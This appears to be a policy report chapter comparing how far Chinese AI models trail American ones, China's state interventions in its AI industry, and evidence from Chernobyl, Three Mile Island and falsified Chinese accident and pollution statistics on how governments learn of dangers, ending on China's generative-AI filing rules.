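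The state supplied much of what these companies used. Most of DeepSeek's engineers trained in China, which produces more science and engineering doctorates than any other country, as Lind (2025) notes in *How China achieved innovation without freedom*. The state support RAND lists includes public research grants, state-backed laboratories, vouchers for subsidised computing and an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups. The national firewall also protects Chinese companies' home market by blocking ChatGPT and its American rivals, although their developers do not offer them in China anyway.

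Chinese language-model companies are protected from foreign competitors but still face strong competition from each other. By April 2026 domestic rivals had erased DeepSeek's lead within China, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. RAND concludes that private companies drive most of the sector's growth and that state support makes them more competitive. Nobody has measured how much each kind of support contributed. Education probably contributed most, and it is also the kind that democracies provide most readily.

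### How far behind the Chinese models are

The gap between American and Chinese models is usually measured in months, as the time since American models were as good as the best Chinese ones are now. Epoch AI measures it with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, runs its own tests, some with questions it keeps private. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports estimates from UK AISI, Britain's AI testing institute, for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made a more informal estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in *On Kimi K3*.

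| Source and period | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, mid-2026, via NDTV | Open-weight and closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| Mowshowitz, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and closed models | At least 4 months, probably 6 |

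Part of the disagreement arises because there are several correct ways to calculate the lag. Companies release models every few months, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains that one can count from the American model just below it, from the one just above it, or between trend lines. R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index in January 2025, above OpenAI's four-month-old o1-mini (136.6) but below its one-month-old o1 (142.7). The lag was therefore four months counting from o1-mini, one month counting from o1, or about three months using a straight line between the two.

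Epoch AI's own figures for 2026 show the same problem. Open-weight models trailed by four months on average, but also by 8 index points. Epoch AI reports that the top score has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate an 8-point gain takes nearly seven months. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese model was 8.7 points behind the best American one, so the gap may have shrunk in months while hardly changing in points.

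DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The two sets of results agree fairly well on mathematics and school-style science questions but diverge on newer or private tests. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. GPT-5.5 leads by 460 points on CAISI's overall scale, where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so it should solve a task about 93% of the time if V4 Pro solves it half the time. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the result, but it fixed its list of tests in advance, and its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

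The gap between Chinese and American models varies by task. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came first in a ranking of web-page coding based on human preferences, but solved only about 39% of Epoch AI's hardest mathematics problems, where some American models were near 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. It came second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in Artificial Analysis's tests of office tasks, reported in *Kimi K3* (2026). It did much worse at breaking into software, which the British and American institutes tested together for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The leading American models, with their safeguards switched off, gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide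 margin*. Companies in both countries have released stronger models since.

Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, as Caixin Global (2026) reported. This widely quoted figure may make the two countries look closer than they are, because a small percentage difference in test scores can represent a substantial lead. The 8.7-point gap on Epoch AI's index at the end of 2025, for example, was less than 6% of the top score but represented more than seven months of progress.

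Chinese models are often cheaper, though their price advantage shrinks as they improve. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the most similar American model on price and ability. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, costing between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini. Moonshot charges $15 per million words or word-pieces that Kimi K3 writes, up from $4 for its previous model, according to The Merkle's *China's Kimi K3 Challenges OpenAI and Anthropic With Five Major Benchmark Wins*. On the office tasks, Kimi K3 cost more to run than Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

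### How much of the gap is computing power

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 16 times as much computing power to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later and scored 5 points lower. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative.

Suppose that the computing power behind the best American models grows fivefold a year, and that better methods make each unit of it three times as useful every year. Effective computing power then grows by a factor of 15 a year. A follower that knows all the same methods but has R times less computing power will be behind by

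lag in years = ln R / ln 15

With R = 16, the predicted lag is about one year. The observed lag of seven months corresponds to an R of only about 5, so on these assumptions Chinese companies get roughly three times as much out of each unit of computing power as their American rivals do. The difference in chips could therefore be enough to cause a larger gap than the one observed, and Chinese companies may have narrowed it through efficiency or by learning from American models.

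The calculation excludes the chips that companies use for experiments, which may matter as much as the final training run. Qian regards the supply of advanced chips and memory as the binding constraint, and says it leaves researchers in China less free to try out ideas and earning about an eighth of what American companies pay. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic. Of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Pay depends on investment as well as chips, and American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in the Stanford report's latest count.

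Export controls and the difficulty of making advanced chips caused most of the chip shortage, but some of it is now Beijing's own doing.

### The crackdown and its easing

In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the record share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. Over the next two years they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power, fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan over its handling of data, and shut down most for-profit school tutoring.

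Daron Acemoglu wrote in Project Syndicate in October 2022 that Chinese companies were now focused on pleasing officials instead of innovating, and that the country's AI was lagging despite being the government's top scientific priority. His own research with Jie Zhou and David Yang suggested that academics were choosing topics to please their deans and department heads, and that research quality was suffering. He expected the problems to get worse as Xi Jinping tightened his control.

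R1 appeared 27 months later, which counts against the forecast, at least for AI. But the forecast's main condition did not hold, because the government eased off from about 2023. In February 2025 Xi met a group of entrepreneurs that included Liang and Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma.

The crackdown cost shareholders a great deal of money, but it is unclear whether it slowed AI. It might have frightened off investors, or pushed engineers out of shopping and delivery apps and into fields the government preferred. Nobody has separated these effects from those of the pandemic and American sanctions.

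### Chips, travel and foreign owners

Of the government's interventions, pressure to use Chinese chips has the best evidence of harm. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, from unnamed sources, that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Persistent technical problems reportedly delayed the model, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training. ChinaTalk reported that in the same month China's main internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned large technology companies and pressed them to order fewer Nvidia H20 chips.

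In January 2026 the American government approved sales of the more powerful H200, but disagreements in both countries over terms held up deliveries. Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* reports that President Trump later said Beijing had largely refused to let companies buy the chips because "they want to develop their own". If he is right, Chinese companies are short of computing power partly because of their own government, though we do not know how many chips they would otherwise have bought.

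DeepSeek has since moved closer to Huawei. It adapted V4 to run on Ascend chips, and Huawei said its chips did some of the training. In June the Shenzhen government claimed that 1,000 Ascend chips had handled post-training for V4 Pro (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese chips ran finished models well but were still weak at training.

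Full training on Huawei chips is DeepSeek's next step. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that Liang told investors it was a major priority. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a November report in a Chinese newspaper that DeepSeek would use Ascend chips to train V5. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) gives 2027 as the likely date. It is hard to say how much of this is due to political pressure, since a private company that could lose access to Nvidia chips at any time might make the same choice without it.

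The evidence on travel limits is weaker. In 2025 officials advised AI leaders not to visit the United States. By May 2026 some researchers, founders and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed permission to go abroad, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. In September Bloomberg reported that some executives' spouses and children also needed permission (InternetUA, 2026, *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям*). Both Bloomberg reports rely on unnamed sources, and the government has not confirmed them. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) describes new formal rules that let officials stop engineers and founders from leaving.

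So far the harm from these limits is only a prediction. They might keep people in China who would otherwise leave for higher pay, which would help Chinese companies in the short run. But they also give an ambitious student a reason to leave before becoming important enough to need permission. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that China had done well at attracting talent home, but that these returns might now be "one way journeys".

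Intervention in ownership is much better documented. The Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect made Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. After the US Treasury scrutinised an American investment in the company, it moved to Singapore in mid-2025 and laid off most of its staff in China. Meta bought it for about $2 billion that December. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that Chinese authorities barred two of the founders from leaving the country in March 2026, and that the state planning agency ordered the companies to undo the completed sale in April. Meta told the Associated Press that the deal had complied fully with the law (*China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026). *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that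 Meta nevertheless cut its operational and data links with Manus by June. In August Manus told users that it was becoming independent again (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026).

Blocking the sale of Manus did little direct damage to Chinese model development, since Manus was a product company. The larger risk is to investment. According to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*, Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance now need approval to take American money, and Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, said founders would learn that "if you start in China, you stay in China". An investor who cannot sell to the highest bidder will pay less for a share of the company. No published figures show that this has reduced investment in Chinese AI.

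The state's attention has also changed DeepSeek's product. A Lingua Sinica writer who visited Chinese AI companies in May 2026 found that DeepSeek's answers on political topics had become more guarded since the leadership endorsed the company. Models from Z.ai and Moonshot discussed human rights more readily. One person told the writer that the CAC was leaving developers fairly free for now. But in September the agency was reportedly checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' requests to Anthropic's Claude, an American model.

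### Three readings of the same companies

Jennifer Lind, Carl Benedikt Frey, and the economists Di Guo and Chenggang Xu disagree about where this leads.

Lind thinks China has solved what the political scientist Samuel Huntington called the "king's dilemma", in which rulers who keep tight control hold back growth and rulers who loosen it risk losing power. In *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (Chatham House, 2025), she writes that the party compromised by tolerating private companies, good universities and foreign travel under its oversight. It censored mostly by making information inconvenient to find. She told Hendrix in an interview, *Unpacking the Rise of 'Smart Authoritarianism' in China* (2026), that this control slows growth somewhat and that the leaders accept this.

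Frey thinks China is undoing this compromise. Licences, credit and contracts increasingly go to politically reliable conglomerates, and local governments experiment less. Companies with weak political connections, such as DeepSeek, tend to be the most innovative, but no independent law protects them if officials turn against them.

Guo and Xu (2026) put more weight on the economy in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*. Xu helped develop the soft budget constraint theory of Soviet computing. He and Guo argue that the party can produce a DeepSeek, as the Soviet Union produced Sputnik, but that an industrial revolution needs a long series of innovations and customers who can pay for them. In their view, weak demand, falling prices and debt-financed state projects prevent such a revolution in China. They put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%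 and China's at 15%.

None of these writers makes forecasts precise enough to test directly, but their arguments imply different things about the next few years.

| | Lind | Frey | Guo and Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which companies do best | Private companies under party oversight | Companies with weak political ties | A few isolated successes |
| What the state does | Tightens, then eases before the damage is lasting | Keeps centralising | Keeps funding projects that it directs |
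| Lag behind American models | Stays short | Grows | Grows |

The lag has not grown so far. UK AISI put it at six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months in mid-2026. This favours Lind only modestly, because Frey wrote in September 2025 and Guo and Xu in January 2026, and bad policy near the frontier can take many years to show up in results.

Lind's explanation of the crackdown also fits what happened. But her theory allows for both tightening and easing, so it is hard to refute unless she specifies how much tightening would be too much. The travel limits are a good test, because she lists freedom to travel and join global research networks among the things that made China innovative. If the limits last and Chinese AI does not suffer, she was wrong about the importance of those freedoms. If it does suffer, the leaders were less careful than she thinks.

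She also writes that China "has certainly reached the technological frontier". This is true of batteries, electric cars and drones, where Chinese companies lead the world, but Chinese language models are still several months behind the frontier.

Frey is right that the state's chosen champions did not produce the breakthrough. DeepSeek has also influenced other companies more than one would expect from its test scores. Moonshot based the design of Kimi K2 on DeepSeek's work, and Chinese engineers credit DeepSeek with persuading the whole industry to release open-weight models. But companies do not seem to need weak political ties to build competitive models. Alibaba was one of the ministry's champions, and its Qwen3-Max matched the best models from DeepSeek and Moonshot at the end of 2025. Z.ai took money from several city governments and still competes with those two companies.

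Later results have counted against Frey's argument that larger models would not bring breakthroughs by themselves. He noted that language models scored only about 5% on a reasoning test called ARC. In April 2026, CAISI measured GPT-5.5 at 79% and V4 Pro at 46% on a harder version. Better training methods contributed to these gains as well as scale, but companies that could concentrate enormous computing power have so far had an advantage.

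Guo and Xu have good evidence for their claims about computing power and customers. They report that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, while the leading Chinese models each had between 10 and 150 million monthly users, who often paid little or nothing. With less revenue, the Chinese companies can buy fewer chips, which makes it harder to serve more users.

Their comparison with Sputnik is less convincing. In November 2025 CAISI noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were producing models close to the best in the country, so DeepSeek is no longer an isolated success. Soft budget constraints are also more typical of chip factories than of AI start-ups, most of which depend on private investors who can refuse to fund them. The claim that industrial revolutions happen only under democratic capitalism is doubtful, given the German Empire's industrial record and how few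 British men could vote when Britain industrialised.

### Whether following closely counts as innovation

All three readings leave open how much a follower's success proves. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that training a model to reason at length made it much better at mathematics and programming, but did not explain how to do it. DeepSeek invented its own method and published it with R1 four months later. But OpenAI had already spent the money to show that the idea worked, much as the Americans had shown Stalin that an atomic bomb was possible.

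Chinese companies may also learn directly from American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In April 2026 the White House accused China of taking American AI companies' intellectual property on an industrial scale. DeepSeek has said it did not intentionally train on text generated by OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude clearly helped Kimi K3 but explains only part of its ability, since the model is also much larger than earlier open-weight ones. A writer for Lingua Sinica met engineers in China who were building their models using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, even though it is blocked there.

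Getting similar results from far fewer chips is a useful innovation, and companies elsewhere have adopted some of DeepSeek's methods. But it is weaker evidence of the ability to choose among untried directions, which matters most in the distance-to-frontier theory. We would expect a steady lag of several months from a country that lacks this ability, but also from inventive companies with too few chips. The second explanation would seem much more plausible if the chip shortage eased and the lag disappeared, or if a Chinese model had an important new capability that American companies had to copy.

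## Accident reporting in the Soviet Union and China

A government can order a company it controls to fix a danger only after somebody has reported the danger. The claim that authoritarian governments hear bad news too late, or never, is hard to test because successful cover-ups leave no evidence. But investigators have reconstructed what Soviet engineers knew before the Chernobyl accident, and economists have caught Chinese officials altering figures on deaths and air pollution.

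### What Soviet engineers knew before Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 an explosion destroyed Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine during a test of its electrical supply. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months. The fullest official account is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), also called INSAG-7. It reprints a 1991 report by a commission that the Soviet nuclear regulator appointed.

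The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design that used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and water to carry away the heat. It had two serious faults. First, the water also absorbed some neutrons, so when more of it boiled, the reaction could speed up and boil still more. Second, the control rods, which operators lowered into the core to slow the reaction, each had a length of graphite hanging below them. When a rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water sat under the graphite. Lowering the rod replaced that water with graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons, so an emergency shutdown could begin by speeding up the reaction at the bottom of the core.

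The danger depended on how much of the control rods' capacity to slow the reaction was already in the core, which operators measured as an equivalent number of rods. According to later calculations, an emergency shutdown with the equivalent of 30 rods in the core slowed the reaction strongly. With 15, it had only a weak effect for the first six seconds, and with 7, it sped up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

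In November 1975, more than ten years before the explosion, an accident at Leningrad Unit 1, the first RBMK, released radioactive material. The official cause was a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel. But the ministry that had designed the reactor set up a group of experts, who in 1976 called for more work on the shutdown system. The Kurchatov Institute, the project's scientific manager, also wanted a faster shutdown system. Nobody acted on this before 1986, and the people who ran RBMK plants never learned the real cause of the accident.

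Operators did get a new rule that required the chief engineer's permission to continue if the count fell below 26 rods, and a shutdown if it fell below 15. According to Nuclear Engineering International, staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought the rule was meant to help them spread power evenly through the core. They did not know that breaking it could make the emergency shutdown dangerous. The computer that calculated the count was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure.

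In late 1983 engineers measured the rod fault directly while starting up two new reactors, at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl Unit 4. The Kurchatov Institute warned that further analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants about the fault and said he would limit how many rods operators could raise completely, but he never did. According to the IAEA, many people believed that the conditions in which the fault mattered would never arise.

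The designer did write to the plants, so this was not simple secrecy, but nobody outside the design organisations had the power to make him follow up. Until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator was a division of the ministry responsible for the design. In 1975 the regulator approved a safety report on Unit 4 that mentioned no breaches of the safety rules, although the 1991 commission found that the design broke many of them.

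### The American warning that got lost

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Misleading instrument readings led the operators to think the system was too full, so they cut back the emergency water supply. About half the core melted, but the plant released very little radiation.

Almost the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a reactor made by Babcock & Wilcox. The reactor was running at low power, and the crew recognised the leak after about 20 minutes and closed a second valve. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, by their shift supervisor, Derivan, describes how closely the two events matched at the start.

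Two engineers at Babcock & Wilcox tried to warn the company's customers. Joe Kelly sent a memo in November 1977. According to Devanney, in *A Little Background*, the department in charge of operator training replied sarcastically that the Davis-Besse operators had done the right thing. Bert Dunn, who was responsible for emergency cooling, sent a stronger memo in February 1978. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) wrote that Dunn's memo "fell between the cracks" and concluded that it could have prevented the accident. The same type of valve had already stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox reactors, and the company had not told its customers.

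The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, also knew about Davis-Besse and did not pass on the lesson. James Creswell, one of its inspectors, took his concerns to two commissioners, but he met them only six days before the accident.

Up to this point the two countries failed in much the same way. Engineers found a fault, the managers who would have had to act on it played it down, and the operators weren't told. Creswell could at least take his concerns past his own managers, and an engineer at another utility had independently written a report on the same problem. These were extra chances to catch the mistake, but neither worked in time.

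### Who took the blame

The American inquiry into Three Mile Island was quick and embarrassed powerful people. President Carter appointed a commission within two weeks of the accident, and its report, published in October 1979, found that both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had disregarded earlier warnings. The same year, the nuclear industry set up a body to inspect plants and circulate reports of their mistakes. The plant's owner sued Babcock & Wilcox and settled in 1983. Devanney recounts in *TMI Lessons* that the owner also sought $4 billion from the NRC for not passing on the Davis-Besse warning, but lost.

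Before the accident at Three Mile Island, operators had been falsifying tests for leaks of cooling water. Harold Hartman, a former operator, told investigators about it, and in 1984 the company that ran the plant pleaded guilty to a criminal charge. A private company in a democracy had faked its safety records, but an employee could expose it to investigators it did not control.

After the Chernobyl explosion, the Soviet government began planning repairs to its reactors before it told the truth about their faults. In less than six weeks it had a list of technical changes, including more neutron absorbers and a higher minimum number of control rods. By early June 1986, government investigators had also received reports describing several design faults. But at a meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet scientists blamed the accident on an extremely unlikely series of violations by the operators.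 They conceded some weaknesses in the design, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, but did not mention the fault in the control rods.

Foreign experts mostly accepted this account. It also suited the Western nuclear industry, because blaming Soviet operators helped reassure people that a similar accident could not happen in the West, as Nuclear Engineering International notes. But some Western analysts could not reproduce the explosion from the data they had, so they looked for a missing cause and identified the rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged the fault in 1987.

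That year a Soviet court sentenced Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, to ten years in prison, of which he served about three. Some of the supposed violations broke no rule. For example, Soviet experts had said in Vienna that operators were not allowed to run the reactor for long below 700 megawatts of heat, but no such limit existed until after the accident.

The 1991 commission put most of the blame on the design. Its chairman had worked at Chernobyl, so it was not entirely neutral, and the IAEA still condemns the operators' decision to change the test on the spot. But nobody seriously disputes that the rod fault existed or that the designers knew about it. An official Soviet body took five years to publish this, compared with seven months for the American inquiry, and did so only after Mikhail Gorbachev had relaxed censorship.

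Regime type is only part of the contrast. Until 1975 a single American agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power, which gave it the same conflict of interest as the Soviet ministry. But Congress, which did not build reactors, had already split that agency up. In the Soviet Union the government owned the plants, designed the reactors and controlled the press, so admitting the fault would have embarrassed everyone who had the power to reveal it.

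### China's ceilings on accidental deaths

In 2004 China's central government tried to make local officials care more about safety. It gave each province an annual limit on several kinds of accidental death, such as deaths in coal mines and fires. Exceeding one of these "death ceilings" would hurt the responsible officials' chances of promotion. Some provinces set similar incentives for city officials.

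A simple calculation shows how such a rule can backfire. Suppose an official loses R when his superiors learn of an accident, and an extra F if they discover that he hid it. Reporting it costs him R. Hiding it costs him p × (R + F) on average, where p is the chance of discovery. He does better by hiding the accident when

p < R / (R + F)

With invented values of R = 10 and F = 30, he hides the accident only if the chance of discovery is below 25%. If the accident would push his province over its ceiling, raising R to, say, 50, he hides it whenever the chance of discovery is below 62.5%, even if he is more likely than not to be caught. The ceiling therefore strengthens his incentive both to prevent accidents and to hide the ones he fails to prevent.

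*The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) looked for lying by comparing reported deaths with each province's ceiling. Officials can make roads and mines safer, but they cannot control the exact number of deaths. Honest figures from many provinces should therefore fall just above the ceiling about as often as just below it. If the ceiling is 1,000, for example, 1,005 deaths should be about as likely as 995.

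The number of reports dropped sharply at the ceiling in every category of death. Fisman and Wang interpret this as a sign of manipulation. The drop could partly reflect real caution, since a province close to its ceiling in December might close its mines for the rest of the year. But it is hard to see how officials could prevent road deaths and fires so precisely.

The test is good at detecting manipulation but cannot measure its extent. A province with 1,005 deaths has to hide only five to meet a ceiling of 1,000. A province that hides 300 deaths and reports 800 would be missed, because its reported count is well below the ceiling.

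Deaths fell more in provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives. Fisman and Wang suggest that incentives at different levels of government reinforce each other. They may be right, but we would also expect this pattern if city and provincial officials both wanted low figures and neither checked the other's. Reporting fewer deaths one year tended to lower the ceiling for the next, so officials had a reason to exaggerate deaths to keep the target easy, but the researchers found no sign that they did.

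China's official total of accidental deaths fell from about 137,000 in 2004 to about 72,000 in 2012. Some of this decline was surely real, because the government closed thousands of small and dangerous coal mines. The decline in road deaths, the largest category, is more doubtful. Hu, Baker and Baker (2011), in *Comparing road traffic mortality rates from police-reported data and death registration data in China*, checked police figures against death certificates. Between 2002 and 2007, the road death rate fell by about a quarter in the police figures but rose slightly in the certificate data. For 2007, the certificates implied more than twice as many deaths as the police reported. Police count only people who die soon after a crash, which explains some of the gap between the totals but not why the trends diverged.

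Mine owners also had reasons to hide deaths. After an explosion killed more than 30 people at a mine in Hebei province in July 2008, weeks before the Beijing Olympics, the owners moved bodies and paid journalists to keep quiet. Local officials helped conceal the accident for almost three months, until someone posted about it online. Fisman told the American Economic Association that anyone designing incentives for safety inspectors should imagine being an inspector and consider how they might manipulate the figures as well as how they might improve safety.

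### Pollution readings that officials could not edit

Chinese cities also used to report their own air pollution, and the figures affected their leaders' careers in the same way. In 2013 the central government declared a "war on pollution" and began installing automatic monitors that uploaded their readings directly. By 2015 the network covered 367 cities.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) used the switch to automatic pollution monitoring to measure how much cities had been under-reporting in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* They used news reports to find the date of the switch in each of 123 cities, with 654 monitoring stations in total, and compared readings just before and just after it. Pollution changes with the weather and the season, but a new monitoring system should not make it jump, so a sudden rise in readings at the switch would suggest earlier under-reporting.

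Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. The American Economic Association puts the average increase at 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre, which alone is nearly twice the World Health Organization's recommended annual maximum. Readings rose in more than 70% of the cities, and the increase was statistically significant in 33 of them.

In their working paper, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) found that under-reporting was greater in poorer and more polluted cities. The link with pollution fits cheating well, because officials in polluted cities had more to hide. But new equipment might read higher than old equipment even if nobody had cheated, and if the old equipment read everything too low, its errors would also be largest where the air was dirtiest. The link with income is harder to explain by equipment.

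The false readings misled Beijing and probably also harmed people's health, because people who thought the air was cleaner than it was bought less protection. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney report in *Replication* that online searches for face masks and air filters increased after automation, with mask searches rising by 200%.

Automation raised p, the chance in the earlier calculation that a false report would be discovered. This happened without free elections or a free press, which is good evidence that an authoritarian government can sometimes get honest information from its officials. But it required a machine that could measure the problem, a central government that wanted accurate data, and local officials who could not alter it.

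Officials soon found that they could still alter the air reaching the sensors. Some sprayed water nearby, and officials in the city of Xi'an stuffed cotton into the sensors. In response, the central government put six private companies in charge of running the stations in 2016. To reduce local officials' influence, it paid the companies itself and did not let any one company run stations in every city of a large province.

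Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) argue in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that many cities won over their new monitors by giving them other work. The chance that a city had given a contract to the company running its stations rose by 16.6 percentage points from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted. After such a contract, pollution readings from the stations fell but satellite measurements did not, and officials took less action against polluting firms within 15 kilometres of a station. Fisman and colleagues estimate that in these cities collusion cancelled 65–130% of the improvement from the 2016 reform.

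The economist Lin Yang (2026) raises good objections in *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"*. A city might hire the company simply because it already works there. The satellite data cover areas about 10 kilometres across, so if a city moved polluters a few kilometres away from its monitors, the monitor readings would fall without being falsified and the satellites would miss the change. She also points out that local officials used to falsify data for free and now have to pay for it with contracts, which is still progress.

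Moving polluters would not be honest in a wider sense. He, Wang and Zhang found something similar in China's rivers, where a monitor can detect only pollution from upstream. Local officials were stricter with polluters just upstream of a monitor than with those just downstream.

The central government has also increased the penalties for tampering with sensors. In the city of Linfen, officials and employees of one of the six companies blocked and sprayed sensors, reducing readings by 30–50%. In 2018 the authorities detained 16 people, and a court sentenced the former head of the city's environmental bureau to two years in prison. The company lost its licence to do the work. Taking power away from local government can also help. *Curbing Elite Capture or Enhancing Resources* studied a 2016 reform that moved control of environmental inspectors from counties to cities, and found that it could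 reduce air pollution, probably because county leaders could no longer protect local firms.

Local governments in democracies also manipulate pollution data. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas where groups of monitors seemed to be switched off strategically. A monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. The problem seems to have been much more common in China, although the two studies looked for different kinds of cheating.

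### When the central government prefers silence

China's central government had not always wanted accurate pollution figures. From 2008 the American embassy in Beijing published readings from a monitor on its roof, which often showed far worse pollution than the city's figures did. In 2012 a Chinese environment official asked foreign embassies to stop publishing such data. But public anger about smog was growing, and within a year China was publishing its own figures for the most harmful particles in dozens of cities. The central government could check its local officials without a free press, but embarrassment from outside probably helped persuade it to do so.

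The Chinese government still limited who else could discuss air pollution. In early 2015 the journalist Chai Jing released *Under the Dome*, a documentary about smog that criticised state oil companies and weak enforcement. It had hundreds of millions of views before Chinese websites removed it about a week later.

The local staff at Chernobyl needed to hear about the fault from the organisations above them, which already knew about it. More central control would not have solved this, because the central ministry had approved the design. The calculation for a local official assumes that his superiors punish concealment. If they would rather not know, the penalty F disappears, and they may instead punish an engineer who insists on reporting a fault.

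Democratic leaders can also want to keep accidents secret. In autumn 1957 a waste tank exploded at the Soviet Union's Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals, and within two weeks a reactor caught fire at Windscale in north-west England. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan suppressed the full technical report on the British fire, partly because he feared it would damage nuclear cooperation with the United States, and it stayed secret for 30 years. But the British public knew about the fire within days, when the government banned the sale of milk from nearby farms. The Soviet government evacuated thousands of people around Mayak without telling them why and did not admit the explosion until 1989.

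Automatic monitoring works only for dangers that a sensor can measure. No sensor would have found the fault in Chernobyl's control rods, and sensors would also miss many AI incidents. Outsiders can check an organisation's reports of such dangers only if they have access to the evidence. Fisman and colleagues relied on a government database that listed nearly all public contracts since 2015. In 2024 the Chinese government began limiting the public to the most recent three years of contracts, so other researchers can no longer look up the contracts from 2016 there.

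## China's rules for generative AI and AI agents

The Chinese government relies mainly on companies' reports about their own products to judge whether a language model is dangerous. Before offering a chatbot to the public in mainland China, a company usually has to test it and file the results with the CAC, the country's main internet regulator. The government could use this requirement to keep dangerous models off the market, provided the tests are designed to identify them.

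### Before a public launch

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023. It issued the final version with six other regulators that July, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The final rules, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), are binding and took effect in August. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. Providers must also stop illegal output, report it to regulators and explain their training data to inspectors. Regulators can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation.

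The measures do not explain how to assess a model. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, explained this in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A company can assess itself, but its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance have to sign the report.

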